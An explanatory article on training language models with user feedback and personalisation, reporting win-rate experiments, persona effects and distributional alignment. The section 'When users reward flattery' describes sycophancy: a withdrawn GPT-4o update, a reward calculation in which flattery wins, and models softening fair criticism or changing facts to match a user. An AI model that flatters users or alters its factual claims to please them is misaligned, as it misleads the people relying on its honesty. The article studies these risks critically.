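The test used held-out later conversations from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, judging how well they suited the user and how well they followed the request. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won, with and without a persona in the prompt.

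| Training | No persona in prompt | Persona in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 31.3 |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3 | 47.3 |
| Rewrites made with the user's feedback | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Answers chosen using the persona | 51.3 | 52.5 |

When the prompt had no persona, training on rewrites based on users' feedback raised the win rate by 19.5 points. Training on rewrites made without feedback raised it by 13.8 points, about 70% as much, so most of the gain didn't depend on the feedback.

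Training on feedback helped more when the prompt included a persona. With a persona, the feedback-trained model beat the one trained without feedback by 7.9 points on how well its answers suited the user, but without a persona it won by only 2.1 points. Corrections from many people seem to have taught the model how to use information about a person, but it still needed that information when answering.

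The experiment may understate the value of feedback, because Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's in the training data but kept the users' messages. A user who complained that ChatGPT's answer was too long might not have had that complaint about Llama's.

In a smaller test, ten people preferred the feedback-trained model's answers to the original Llama's 72.6% of the time. The judges hadn't written the requests themselves, so the result may reflect general quality as much as personal fit.

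Feedback can improve a model's ability as well as its guesses about users. Jin and colleagues also trained Llama on 10,000 faulty mathematics solutions, with simulated users who pointed out where the mistakes were but didn't correct them. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

### When users reward flattery

Users' messages can be poor training data. Some are harmful, some contradict earlier requests, and some ask for something most people wouldn't want. Jin and colleagues' method improved the win rate by 23.4 points with its filtering step, but by only 2.5 points without it.

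Training on users' feedback can go wrong in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic GPT-4o update and partly blamed a training signal based on users' ratings.

Even a small preference for flattery can matter if ratings carry enough weight. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 for quality and gets a thumbs-up from 60% of raters, while a flattering one scores 0.9 and gets a thumbs-up from 80%. If the total reward is quality plus $w$ times the approval rate, the flattering answer wins when

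$$0.9 + 0.8w > 1.0 + 0.6w$$

which is true whenever $w$ is above 0.5. Below that, the same ratings do no harm in this example. The problem depends on the other training signals as well as on what users like.

Written follow-ups contain more information than ratings but, like ratings, they could train a model to be sycophantic. If a user objects to fair criticism of their business plan, the model may write a softer version, which then becomes the preferred answer in training. A general quality filter might reject that version, but one that considers the user's preferences might keep it if the persona describes someone who likes encouragement. Jin and colleagues tested personalisation, instruction-following and reasoning, but not sycophancy.

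A user who asks for gentler criticism changes their own conversation, but when a developer trains a model on thousands of such requests, the model may also give gentler criticism to people who never asked for it.

### How far should a model adapt?

No single default can suit people who want different things, even if the developer knows exactly how many people want each. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) uses a survey question about increasing education spending to improve life for future generations. This was a top priority for 53.8% of people, important but not a top priority for 34.0%, and a lower priority for 8.2%, while 3.9% opposed it.

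A model that always guessed "top priority" would match a randomly chosen person 53.8% of the time, compared with about 41% if it gave each answer as often as people do. To exceed 53.8%, it would need information about the person.

Jo trained a very small model to reproduce the spread of answers to questions like this, and it became more representative on new questions too. But a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability. Making a model represent the public can therefore have unexpected drawbacks, and it still gives the model no information about who is asking.

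Information about the user can also mislead a model. In Jin and colleagues' tests, adding a persona to the prompt slightly lowered all five models' scores for following the current request, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. A user's history may distract the model from what the user wants now.

Guesses based on appearance are even riskier. OpenAI gives the example of someone in traditional dress who asks over video for dinner recipes. The model should ask about cuisines or ingredients, because choosing recipes to match the clothes would be presumptuous and might offend.

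Adaptation can also give users what they want now at the expense of what they would want after some thought. Askell and Carlsmith accept reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so writing it for them is fine. If they have said they want to improve, doing all the work for them is less helpful, even if they enjoy the convenience.

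OpenAI's distinction between style and truthfulness sets a sensible limit on what a model should infer about a user. Users can see and correct a model's wrong guess that they want a casual tone, but they may never find out if it guesses that they want agreement and changes its factual claims to match. Requiring an explicit instruction, such as a request for made-up statistics in a satirical article, means the user at least knows the facts have changed.
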